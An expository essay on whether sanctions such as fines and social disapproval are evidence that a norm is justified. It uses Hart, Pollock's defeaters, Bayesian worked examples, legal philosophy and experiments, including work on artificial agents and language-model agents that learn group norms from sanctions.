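# Sanctions as defeasible evidence of justified norms

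## Sanctions, enforced norms and justified norms

In the study of social norms, a sanction is a cost or an expression of disapproval, such as a frown, a fine or a prison sentence, that someone imposes on a person in response to an act. The enforcer is the person or body that decides whether to impose the sanction, and the target is the person who receives it. People learn many rules by noticing which acts draw sanctions, and researchers have built artificial agents that learn in the same way. Either kind of learner can treat each sanction as settling what the rules are, or as defeasible evidence that the act was wrong, meaning evidence that supports this conclusion but may stop supporting it once more is known.

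The distinction between enforced and justified norms matters because a group can punish people under bad rules and neglect good ones. An enforced norm is a rule whose violation the members or officials of a group regularly sanction. A justified norm is a rule that the people subject to it have good reason to accept, whether or not anyone enforces it. Many rules are both, such as the rule against unprovoked assault. But slave-holding societies punished runaways severely, even though the people they enslaved had no good reason to accept the rule against running away. A norm can also be justified without being enforced. In an office where managers put their own names on their juniors' work and nobody shows even mild disapproval, the rule against taking credit for other people's work is not enforced, but the reasons for it are as good as they are anywhere else.

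Most cases are harder to judge than these. In one hypothetical town, the council fines people who sell food from carts in the main square and puts the money into its own budget. Shopkeepers around the square, who compete with the carts, asked for the rule. The council says that it is protecting hygiene. Most of the people it has fined are recent migrants. The council is the enforcer, the cart sellers are the targets, and the ban on carts is plainly an enforced norm. A resident who knew only about the fines could not tell whether the cart sellers have good reason to accept the ban, and the other facts do not all support the same answer.

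### Why a penalty alone does not make a norm

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a closely related distinction when he criticized John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist who held that laws are general commands backed by a sovereign's threat of punishment. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, objected that this account describes a gunman demanding money, except that the gunman addresses many people who are used to the racket and habitually give in.

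H. L. A. Hart discusses a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. The example appears in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. If the victim hands over the money, we would say that he "was obliged" to do so, but not that he "had an obligation" to. The first remark is mostly about the victim's state of mind, because it means that he expected harm and acted to avoid it. Whether someone has an obligation does not depend on his state of mind. A man can have an obligation to report for military service while believing, perhaps correctly, that nobody will catch him if he stays at home.

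Austin and some later theorists defined an obligation as the likelihood of being punished for disobedience, whatever the person fears. Hart replies that, on this definition, it would be a contradiction to say that a man has an obligation to serve but runs no risk because he has bribed the police. Yet people often say such things and understand each other. His deeper objection is that where a rule exists, breaking it gives others a *reason* for their hostile reaction, and a prediction of the reaction leaves out that reason. Hart still sees a connection between obligations and sanctions. He grants that there would be little point in telling people about their obligations under a legal system that had generally stopped punishing disobedience.

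Hart also describes an observer who watches a group from outside and records only what its members do and how they react to one another. After a while he can predict fairly well which acts will meet with hostility, and could use that knowledge to live among the group without trouble. Hart compares him to someone who has watched a traffic light for some time and reports that traffic will probably stop when it turns red. The report is accurate, but he treats the light only as a sign that traffic will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. He misses what makes it a rule, which is that the drivers take the red light as a signal *for them* to stop.

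A rule, on this account, needs people who accept it as a standard, but Hart did not think that their acceptance makes it justified. According to Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticises people who break it, does not criticise others for criticising rule-breakers, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong" when making such criticisms. People can do all of this out of self-interest, deference to tradition or a wish to fit in. Some do it while more or less aware that the rule is morally objectionable, and a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. So the ban could be a bad rule while the inspectors, the shopkeepers and even some of the cart sellers sincerely say that people ought to obey it.

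In the 1958 article, Hart credits Austin and the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham with seeing that a rule may be law although it is immoral, and may be morally desirable without being law. Bentham worried about two kinds of people who deny this. The anarchist reasons that a bad law is no law and that he may disregard it. The reactionary infers from the mere existence of a law that it is good, and so stops criticism before it can start. Bentham had statutes in mind, but the reactionary's inference is just as poor when the evidence is a pattern of informal sanctions, such as frowns and gossip.

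### Sanctions as ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is data that a designer takes as correct by definition and uses to score a learner's answers. When a program is trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, its answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the photograph's label, even if the person who labeled it made a mistake. A learner that treats sanctions as ground truth takes every punished act to be a violation and every unpunished act to be acceptable. It can fail to predict what enforcers will do, but it cannot conclude that they were mistaken.

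In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an agent that learns this way. The work is old by the field's standards, and its mechanism is simple enough to follow in full.

In one of the study's two simulated games, the agents share a field of berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. None of them favours blue. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. Every agent can fire a beam at others nearby. One hit freezes the target for 25 time-steps and leaves a mark. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target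 from the game for another 25 steps and deducts ten points.

Learning then proceeds as follows.

1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the game records a sanctioning opportunity. If the first agent fires, that is a disapproval event. If it holds its fire, that is an approval event.
2. The game broadcasts every such event to all the agents, together with the scene as it looked to the potential enforcer just beforehand. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so a single image shows who has been planting what and who has been idling.
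3. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at the scene and outputs a probability *p* that the group would punish the agent in it. The error for each event is −log *p* if a shot followed and −log(1 − *p*) if none did. A classifier that gave a 90 per cent chance of punishment has an error of about 0.1 if the shot came and about 2.3 if it did not.
4. The classifier's output then shapes the agent's own rewards. An agent that fires when *p* is at least one half earns a bonus, α. An agent that fires when *p* is lower pays a penalty, β, which in most of the experiments was twice the bonus. Holding fire earns and costs nothing.

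Agents therefore learn to punish whatever the group punishes. Because they lose reward when they are hit, they also learn to avoid doing those things. The researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they instead let the classifiers keep learning in the other game, which involves cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell. The researchers were unsure why, but one possibility is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden.

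The method helped agents cooperate. Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. However, the colour a group settled on depended on accidents early in training, and some groups ended up growing blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues do not count this as an error in learning the norm. They write that nothing in their simulated world has any objective normative status, and that an act counts as a transgression only if the group has punished acts like it before. They accept that in some games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling real societies, which have such norms too.

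The scoring rule also treats any unpunished act as approved, whether the act was harmless or the enforcers simply did not care, so the manager who takes credit for a junior's work is labelled as behaving acceptably. Nor does the label record why an agent fired. Agents in these games also shoot rivals to get at food, and the game counts those shots as disapproval too. The researchers suspect that the first pattern their classifiers picked up was something as crude as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". They discuss a similar ambiguity in car horns, which drivers use both to rebuke and to warn, and observe that people can usually tell from the context which was meant. Their agent has no way to do this. A classifier trained on the town council's fines would have the same problem, because a fine that keeps bad food off the square and a fine that protects the shopkeepers'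 takings would both be labelled 1 in its training data.

### Telling a rule from the habits around it

That classifier receives examples already labelled as punished or unpunished, but a newcomer to a real group often gets a cold silence and has to work out what it was for. In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested how well agents built on large language models do this.

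In the experiment, a newcomer agent joins two established agents to debate the answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Each agent gives an answer with its reasoning, sees a summary of what the others said, and then revises its answer. The established agents follow a rule that the newcomer does not know. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, they share their reasoning, which makes the newcomer more likely to answer correctly. If the message breaks the rule, the newcomer receives only the words "No response" and is never told why.

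The researchers wrote 48 rules for this purpose and made them arbitrary on purpose. One requires a dagger symbol somewhere in the message, and another requires the invented word "drendal" wherever "and" would normally stand. A model could not have absorbed such rules from its training text, so if it follows them it must have learned them on the spot. (Arbitrary rules are also a hard case for any test of justification.)

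Memory alone did not get the newcomer far. With a record of the last ten debates to consult, it answered fewer than three questions in ten correctly, well short of what it managed when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even with Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, the memory-only version was largely unable to follow the rules. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft to fit the group's rule before it goes out. They tried four designs:

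- *Direct Edit* imitates the established agents' messages without trying to state a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first writes down what the rule seems to be and then applies it.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps a running estimate of what each established agent believes and enforces.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it refused.

All the designs helped, but some helped more than others. Direct Edit, the only design that never formulates a rule, did best, and its messages followed the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Rules that required inserting a symbol or phrase were much easier to follow than rules about exact counts, which the modules followed only 17 per cent of the time.

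The more revealing test gave individual group members quirks. One established agent might put a star in its messages, for example, but nobody refused to talk to a newcomer who left it out. A learner that understood which behaviour the group enforced would ignore the star. But the better a model followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied, and many models copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one run where the only rule was to include a lightning bolt, the module's written description of the rule also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. Designs that took refusals into account copied somewhat less but still made mistakes. In one run, the Contrastive module missed the actual rule and treated "velmish" as compulsory.

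Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a reason not to copy. They capped messages at 200 words, told the newcomer about the cap, and gave the established agents long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Developmental studies that the researchers cite found that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them. The models' accuracy and rule-following both dropped steeply, by more than half for the strongest model used in the modules. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying anyway. That is the most likely explanation, but it may not account for the whole drop, because these models were already poor at controlling the length of their messages when there were no long-winded habits to copy. Most of them were also small, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

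The established agents in this experiment imposed sanctions by refusing to talk. They refused for only one reason and gained nothing by it, but learners still failed to work out what the refusals were about. The researchers suggest that better learners would have to ask whether the group would have refused a given message if one particular feature had been missing. An onlooker in the town square has to ask the same kind of question. Most of the people the council fines are recent migrants, so the rule in force might be "no carts" or "no carts run by migrants". To tell which, the onlooker has to ask whether the council would have fined the same cart if a long-established local had been running it.

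### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Some researchers think that a learner who has correctly identified the pattern of sanctions has found the norm and has nothing further to discover. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. In their example, if greetings are conventional, someone whose memories were edited so that everybody had always said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello" would now greet people with "duck duck duck". A convention is generic if it holds among strangers across a whole society, unlike the customs of one family.

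Their notion of a sanction is broader than the one at the start of this section, since it includes approval and need not reach its target. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved appallingly has sanctioned the prime minister, who will never hear of it, and has changed the friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave. This helps to explain how people learn rules from gossip about situations they have never been in. The theory also explains why norms vary so much from place to place and why so many concern things of no practical importance, since precedent can hold almost any pattern of sanctioning in place. The authors regard Vinitsky's classifier as compatible with their view. A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), calls sanctioning "the very engine that generates" norms.

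None of this commits them to the reactionary's argument. They write that nothing requires norms to be fair or efficient, and the 2024 paper denies that "appropriate" maps neatly to "morally good", citing slavery as a practice that people once considered appropriate. The theory describes what people treat as appropriate in a given setting, which is often what a newcomer most needs to know. Anyone planning to sell dumplings in the square needs to know about the ban, whatever its merits, and a chatbot that helps to write comedy has to learn that its users expect different language than a bank's customers do. Defining a norm as a pattern of sanctioning leaves open whether the people under a rule have good reason to accept it.

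A defender of the theory could deny that the second question is separate. Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that a community's standards for good reasoning are also norms, which it maintains by sanctioning people who reason badly. Their example is an economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility theory and is rejected. If they are right, "good reason to accept" may refer only to another enforced norm, one about arguments.

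Even so, a norm could be enforced without being justified. Suppose the townspeople also accept, and hold one another to in argument, a rule that officials must not raise money through fines while claiming another purpose. If the council's concern for hygiene turned out to be a pretext for raising money, the ban on carts would be unjustified by the town's own standards, however regularly the council enforced it. Someone could not discover this from a record of who paid which fine, and would have to look into what the council was trying to achieve.

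## How a sanction can be evidence for a justified norm

Suppose an onlooker sees the council fine a dumpling seller and concludes that people should not sell food from carts in the square. She has inferred that the council disapproves of what the seller did, that the town shares a rule against it, and that the rule is justified. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right, and each needs different evidence.

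A fine does not always express disapproval. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw's *Crime Because Punishment?* describes a field study of Israeli day care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Some centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then worth about $2.70, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks, nearly twice as many parents were coming late to those centres, and the number did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had started to treat the fine as a price. Similarly, if the cart sellers pay a small fine every morning and the inspector shows no disapproval, the council may in effect be charging them rent for their pitches.

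Even real disapproval may reflect only one inspector's dislike of carts. To find out whether a group shares a rule, an observer has to watch many of its members, and can learn from what they refrain from doing as well as from what they punish. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built artificial agents that learn this way. The agents gather apples beside a river, and some of the land belongs to particular agents. A newcomer starts by assuming that the others share some set of rules while pursuing their own interests. When it sees them pass over ripe apples on another agent's land, it raises the probability that a rule forbids taking those apples, because otherwise the others would probably have eaten them. The newcomer needs far less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial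 and error.

Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the rules could also converge on one set, because members tried out rules they thought might be in force and others learned by watching them. A false belief that a group shares a rule can therefore become true if enough people act on it, though this does not usually make an unjustified rule justified.

People often infer directly from punishment that an act is wrong. In one experiment with 270 adults, Bregant and colleagues told some participants only that aliens on another planet punish "blicking" but not "gomping", and told others only which of the two acts makes an alien disliked. Across their experiments, people treated punishment as a sign that an act was morally wrong and, above all, harmful. Children also reason from the absence of punishment. In an earlier study by Bregant, Shaw and Katherine Kinzler, children aged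 five to eight considered a world where nobody punishes thieves, and the great majority said that stealing was not "bad".

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock worked out how evidence of this kind can lose its force. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he credits Hart with introducing the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law in 1948. He defines a defeater as information that can oblige someone to give up a conclusion without giving up the premises that led to it, and he distinguishes two kinds of defeater.

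In his example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think her conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She no longer has a good reason to believe Herbert, but she has no reason to think he is wrong either, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that Herbert's testimony is reliable.

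An onlooker who takes the fine as a reason to think the ban justified relies on the council much as the swan-watcher relied on Herbert. If laboratory tests show that food from the carts is as clean as food from the shops, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the ban unjustified, at least if hygiene was the only case for it. If she learns instead that the council keeps the money, she has a reason to trust the fine less as evidence, but no reason to think the ban is bad. Good rules can also raise money, as speed limits do for many councils.

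Learning that the council profits from the ban takes away the support that the ban's existence seemed to give. It should not leave the onlooker more suspicious of a ban on carts than she would have been if nobody had ever enacted one. Self-serving rules are probably worse than others on average, but this is because bodies with something to gain will pass and enforce bad rules that a disinterested body would not.

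Further information can defeat a defeater. If the onlooker learns that the fines go to a national fund instead of the council, the fine regains its force as evidence. Pollock also considers two equally reliable witnesses, one who says it is raining and one who says it is not, and he holds that someone with nothing else to go on should believe neither. An onlooker would be in the same position if an equally trustworthy council in the next town had looked into the matter and decided to license carts.

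The philosopher Scott Sturgeon disputes Pollock's account of undercutting. He argues that an undercutting defeater works only together with a further belief about what one's original belief rests on. Casullo (2016) rejects this and defends Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute matters in practice for anyone who learned a rule from sanctions long ago. A resident may think carts are wrong because she grew up seeing the council fine cart sellers, but have forgotten that this is why. She could then read about the council's budget without noticing that it bears on her opinion.

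In Pollock's scheme an argument is either defeated or undefeated. But the council's interest in the money seems to make the fine weaker evidence that the norm is justified, while still leaving it some evidence. Working out how much weaker requires probabilities.

### One fine, worked through

Say that the onlooker starts out undecided, and gives the hypothesis that the ban is justified a prior probability of 0.5. Bayes' theorem tells her how to revise this when she sees a fine:

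posterior odds = prior odds × P(fine if the ban is justified) / P(fine if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the fine is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. (The numbers that follow are invented, and only the pattern matters.)

Suppose first that the council has nothing to gain. It would fine the seller with probability 0.8 if the ban is justified and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a fine raises the odds that the ban is justified from 1:1 to 4:1, a posterior probability of 0.80.

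Now suppose the council wants the money. It would fine with probability 0.95 if the ban is justified and 0.75 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.27, and the posterior probability that the ban is justified is 0.56. The onlooker learns little from seeing a fine, because one was likely either way. The fine still counts slightly in favour of the ban, as it should if the council's interest undercuts the evidence without rebutting it.

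An onlooker often does not know which kind of council she is dealing with. If she thinks the two equally likely, she averages the probabilities. A fine then has probability 0.875 if the ban is justified and 0.475 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.84 and a posterior of 0.65. This is below 0.68, the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.56, because interested councils fine more often, so the fine raises the probability that this one is interested from 0.5 to 0.63. She therefore updates her opinion of both the rule and the enforcer, and fuller models of motive extend the same calculation to many possible aims.

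Suppose an inspector from the interested council sees the cart and does not issue a fine. The probability of this is 0.05 if the ban is justified and 0.25 if it is not, so the evidence counts 5 to 1 against the ban, and the posterior probability that the ban is justified falls to 0.17. The council wanted the money, so the most likely explanation is that it could not defend the fine. A disinterested council's failure to fine would count only 4 to 1 against the ban. The strength of the evidence from an interested council's restraint depends on the assumed probabilities. If the council fined under an unjustified ban with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, its restraint would count only 2 to 1 against the ban.

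A simpler way to allow for bias is to apply a fixed discount. The onlooker takes the ratio she would use for a disinterested enforcer and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.25, for example, a ratio of 4 becomes 1.41. The table compares the results.

| Treatment of the council | Probability that the ban is justified after a fine | After no fine |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.80 | 0.20 |
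| Interested | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Even odds which it is | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Fixed discount, power 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The discount gives nearly the right answer when an interested council imposes a fine, but a badly wrong one when it doesn't, because it shrinks the strongest evidence in the example along with the weakest. No single power fits both cases, since the fine requires a power of about 0.17 and the absence of a fine requires about 1.16, which is no discount at all. A fixed discount suits an enforcer who is merely careless and errs equally in both directions, but an interested enforcer errs mostly in one. An onlooker can allow for that only if she models what the enforcer wants.

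Such a model can even make a sanction evidence against the norm it enforces. For example, a manager may be more likely to dismiss an employee for accusing him of theft if the accusation is true. The likelihood ratio for the sanction is then below 1, and an onlooker who understands the manager's motive should become more confident that the employee was right to speak up.

### From what people enforce to what is justified

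This reasoning depends on the figures of 0.8 and 0.2, which could not have come from any record of fines. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. The onlooker seems to have done the same, since she began with a fact about a council and ended with a conclusion about what people have good reason to accept.

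The calculation is still open to Hume's objection, but it shows where the missing step is. It assumes that a disinterested council is four times as likely to fine under a justified ban as under an unjustified one, and so that the council can tell the difference to some extent. A sceptic who thinks councils cannot do this will set the two probabilities equal. The ratio is then 1, and even a thousand fines will not change her view. So the onlooker needs a bridging premise, a claim that connects what people enforce with what is justified. There are three main candidates.

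The most direct reason a sanction can be evidence for a justified norm is that enforcers have some moral competence. The legal philosopher Hurd argues in *Challenging Authority* (1991) that people can often check for this competence by assessing a judge's motives and resources, without assessing the verdicts. She is answering the apparent problem that nobody could pick out a good judge of right and wrong without already being one, which she compares to needing to know how a word is spelled before looking it up. A good judge of rules wants to get the answer right, and has the means to gather facts, the time to deliberate and the ability to foresee what one decision implies for others. People can likewise tell how research ought to proceed without being able to do it themselves.

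By this standard the council does well on resources, since it has inspectors and holds debates, but badly on motive. The legislatures of slave-holding societies also had time and information, but many of their members owned slaves. Hurd allows that good institutions can make up for poor motives. In court, lawyers and clients who only want to win may still bring out the truth between them. A right of appeal to a judge who gains nothing from the fines might give the cart sellers a similar safeguard.

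A sanction may also be evidence of a justified norm because many independent judges do better than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem to this effect. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Widespread disapproval would then be much better evidence than one official's disapproval. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, so a prejudice that most people share becomes more dangerous as the crowd grows. Hurd thinks that majority votes might be evidence of what is right, but concedes that showing this would take a good deal of work.

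Enforcers are also rarely independent. If two disinterested councils each investigate carts and ban them, the likelihood ratios multiply to 16 and the posterior reaches 0.94. If the second council copied the first, its ban adds no evidence. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built all learned from the same public record of punishments, so their unanimity was no better evidence than the accidents that started it. Repeated fines by one council raise the same problem, because one motive may explain them all.

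### Rules that last because people punish

The remaining premise is that rules which survive tend to solve some problem. People try out many arrangements and, on this view, drop the ones that serve no purpose, so a rule several generations old has probably been doing some good. This premise does not assume that anyone has moral insight, which is a considerable advantage over the other two.

But punishment can also explain why a rule survives. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that sufficiently severe punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, including behaviour that helps nobody. People will obey a rule if obeying is less bad for them than being punished, whether or not the rule benefits the group. It is harder to explain why anyone punishes. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, those who punish at a loss to themselves provide a benefit that others can enjoy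 without punishing. A group can keep people punishing by also punishing those who don't, but that works equally well for useful and pointless rules.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would use punishment to uphold a harmful rule. At Monash University in Melbourne, 232 students played a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a group account. In the usual version of this game, the group gains when people contribute. Here, in half the groups, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.8 units, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2. In the other groups each member received 0.25 units, so contributing did not change the group's total. In some groups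 of each type, after seeing what everyone had contributed, players could also punish someone by paying one unit to take three away from them.

Punishment raised contributions in both versions. Where contributing was wasteful, players gave an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it. Where contributing made no difference to the group's total, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. In the wasteful version, the extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over the whole game, not counting the cost of the punishment itself. Players caused this small loss, about 43 Australian cents, by punishing people who did what was best for the group.

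Most punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones, and when the researchers asked why, players mostly mentioned fairness or getting others to contribute, so spite was not the only motive. Revenge would have been difficult because the computer gave everyone a new label each round. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 115 people how appropriate each level of contribution was in the wasteful game, and paid them for matching the most common answer to encourage them to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Among the 30 who first saw the record of a real game with punishment, those who saw more punishment tended to condemn non-contributors more strongly, with a rank correlation of about 0.67.

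An observer of these games could have correctly inferred from the punishment that the punishers disapproved of low contributions and that many people shared their view. But the observer would have been mistaken to infer that the rule was a good one. If all four players contribute equally, all four end up poorer, so it is hard to see what reason they have to accept the rule, even as a rule of generosity. Abbink and colleagues cannot rule out, though, that some players acted from a personal ideal of generosity.

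Abbink and colleagues think that players brought a simple rule about fairness or generosity from situations where contributing does help. If so, the rule may well have survived because it solved a different problem. Similarly, the town's ban might date from a time when carts had no refrigeration and have outlived the danger it dealt with.

An hour-long laboratory experiment is also a poor test of how norms develop over centuries. Abbink and colleagues mention the opposing view that evolution has shaped the kinds of norms people readily adopt and enforce, which may limit how bad norms can get. Groups with ruinous rules may collapse or copy more successful neighbours, so a rule's long survival is reasonable evidence that it does not ruin the group that keeps it. Survival is much weaker evidence that a rule is not wasteful or does not harm people who have no power to change it, since slavery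 lasted for millennia.

A rule's survival is also weaker evidence that it is justified when enforcement is heavy, since punishment may be all that sustains it. In the games without punishment, contributions started fairly high and then fell. If townspeople kept avoiding food carts for years after the council stopped issuing fines, that would be better evidence that the ban served some purpose than another decade of fines.

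### Law as evidence of what people ought to do anyway

Legal philosophers have argued over the closely related question of whether the existence of a law is itself a reason to act or only a sign that there are other reasons. Hurd imagines a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility, and asks why he should stay there. She distinguishes advice, requests and commands. Someone who advises a friend to take an umbrella gives him evidence that it will rain, but the reason to take the umbrella is the rain. A request adds a new reason. A command is supposed to settle the matter whatever the other reasons are.

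Hurd argues that laws cannot have the authority of commands, since it would be irrational to act against the balance of reasons merely because somebody said so. She also finds no general ground for treating them as requests. She concludes that laws are at best like advice. If a legislature requires contracts to be in writing, that is evidence that there were already reasons to write them down, such as preventing fraud. On this view, the council's fines cannot make selling dumplings in the square wrong. They may give the seller a selfish reason to stop, as a gunman's threat could, and they may be evidence that selling there was already wrong.

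The legal philosopher Donald Regan holds a similar view. In *Law's Halo* (1986), he denied that there is any general moral obligation to obey the law, but tried to explain why law in a reasonably just society still seems to have moral significance. He developed the idea in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* (1990), which separates *intrinsic* reasons, which matter in themselves, from *indicative* reasons, which only point to other reasons. He counts an authority's directives as indicative. When an indicative reason is unusually reliable, a person may be able to follow it as what he calls an indicator-rule, instead of working through the underlying reasons each time.

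Regan makes a partial exception for coordination. When a government tells everyone to drive on the left, it changes what drivers expect of each other, and those expectations help make driving on the left sensible. Even here, he thinks the directive matters only through its effects. If the council had assigned each cart a pitch to prevent collisions, its fines could help make the scheme worth following by leading sellers to expect each other to keep to it. A hygiene ban does not work this way, because fining someone does not change how safe the food is.

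If a law or a sanction sums up other reasons, someone who treats it as evidence also risks counting those reasons twice. Hurd discusses a client whose lawyer tells her that two witnesses should sign her will. On an account of advice that borrows from Regan, the client may rely on the lawyer or on what she has read in law books, but should not add the two together. Hurd disagrees, because people rightly treat both a thermometer reading and ice on a lake as evidence that it is cold, even though the two have a common cause. Probability theory supports part of each position. The onlooker may use both the fine and the hygiene report that led to it, but once she has read the report, she should ask how much more likely the fine is under a justified ban than under an unjustified one, *given the report's contents*. If the council did nothing except act on the report, the difference may be very small.

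Joseph Raz, whom Hurd and Regan were criticising, thinks that legitimate authorities do more than supply evidence. Darwall (2011) states Raz's test in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. An authority is normally legitimate over someone who would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by treating its directives as authoritative. When an authority passes this test, its directives replace some of those reasons. They are exclusionary, so the person should not act on certain reasons for doing otherwise.

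Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes Raz's example of Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment and is too tired to trust her judgement. She turns it down, but insists that she has not found the reasons against it stronger than those for it. She has a reason not to act on the merits at all. Himma replies that an ordinary weighing of reasons can describe her decision just as well, and argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Darwall accepts that legitimate directives exclude other reasons, but thinks that Raz has given the wrong kind of ground for this. For example, someone might manage her savings better by doing whatever a financial expert says, without owing the expert obedience.

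If Raz is right, a cart seller under a legitimate council should stop selling in the square and should not reopen the question every morning. But the fine does not show that the council is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, emphasises that Raz thinks people are justified in following an authority only if they can know it is legitimate, and doubts that his test makes this possible. A council that wants money is also less likely to help sellers act on the reasons that apply to them, so its interest in money weakens its claim to obedience as well as the fine's value as evidence. And because exclusionary reasons restrict what people act on, not what they believe, a seller could obey the ban while believing it is mistaken and arguing, on all the evidence, that the council should repeal it.

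Another reason for caution applies even to well-meaning enforcers. Hurd discusses an argument by Larry Alexander, who agrees with her that law is at best evidence of what people ought to do. Individuals who decide for themselves when to break a rule will sometimes be wrong, and their mistakes may do more damage than the institution's. So there may be good reason to punish people who break a sound rule, even when they were right to break it that time. For example, a conscientious council might fine a seller who brought her cart into the square to feed people during a flood. An onlooker who knew the council reasoned this way could take the fine as evidence that the ban was a good rule, but not that the seller had done anything wrong that day.

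## Inferring an enforcer's motives and the wrongness of an act together

When the council fines a dumpling seller, an onlooker might suspect that it wants the money, dislikes migrants, or thinks selling from a cart deserves a fine of that size. She could use the fine to judge the council's motives if she already knew how wrong the selling was, or to judge the selling if she already knew the motives. Usually she is unsure of both and has to infer them together from the fine.

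In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) proposed a model of how people infer an enforcer's motives and the wrongness of an act together, and tested it on more than 1,200 American adults. Saxe, a cognitive scientist, explains the idea in MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) with the example of a toddler who bites a sibling and has to sit in time-out. The parent thinks the punishment is proportionate and teaches the child not to bite. But if the toddler thought biting was a reasonable tactic in a squabble, he may conclude only that the parent is unfair. They can reach these different conclusions even if both know exactly what happened and neither reasons badly.

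### How observers picture the enforcer's choice

The model is an example of inverse planning, which means inferring someone's beliefs and aims by asking which ones would have made their action a sensible choice. If a colleague walks past two cafés to buy coffee at a third, we infer that she prefers the third or thinks the others are closed. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes the two parts of such a model. The first, a forward model, simulates how a roughly rational person with given beliefs and aims would act. The second uses Bayes' theorem to infer from an action the beliefs and aims that probably produced it.

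For punishment, the forward model has to describe an enforcer, whom the researchers call "the authority". They assume that observers imagine the enforcer comparing all the possible responses to an act, including doing nothing, and adding up three consequences of each. For a response *p*, the total is

U_total(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α₁ × α_self × U_self(p)

Each U is a consequence, and the α with the matching label is the weight that the enforcer gives it. (α₀ and α₁ are constants that set the scale of the last two terms.)

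- U_target is the effect on the target. It is zero if the enforcer does nothing, and more negative the more the punishment hurts. Its weight, the enforcer's *bias*, runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An enforcer with a negative weight wants the target to suffer, and one with a positive weight wants to protect him. An impartial enforcer's weight is close to zero.
- U_self is what the enforcer gains or loses directly. It is positive if he keeps the fine and negative if punishing costs him something. Its weight, his *selfishness*, runs from 0 to 1.
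- U_justice is how well the response fits the act. It is highest when the punishment is proportionate. Its weight, his *justice motive*, also runs from 0 to 1.

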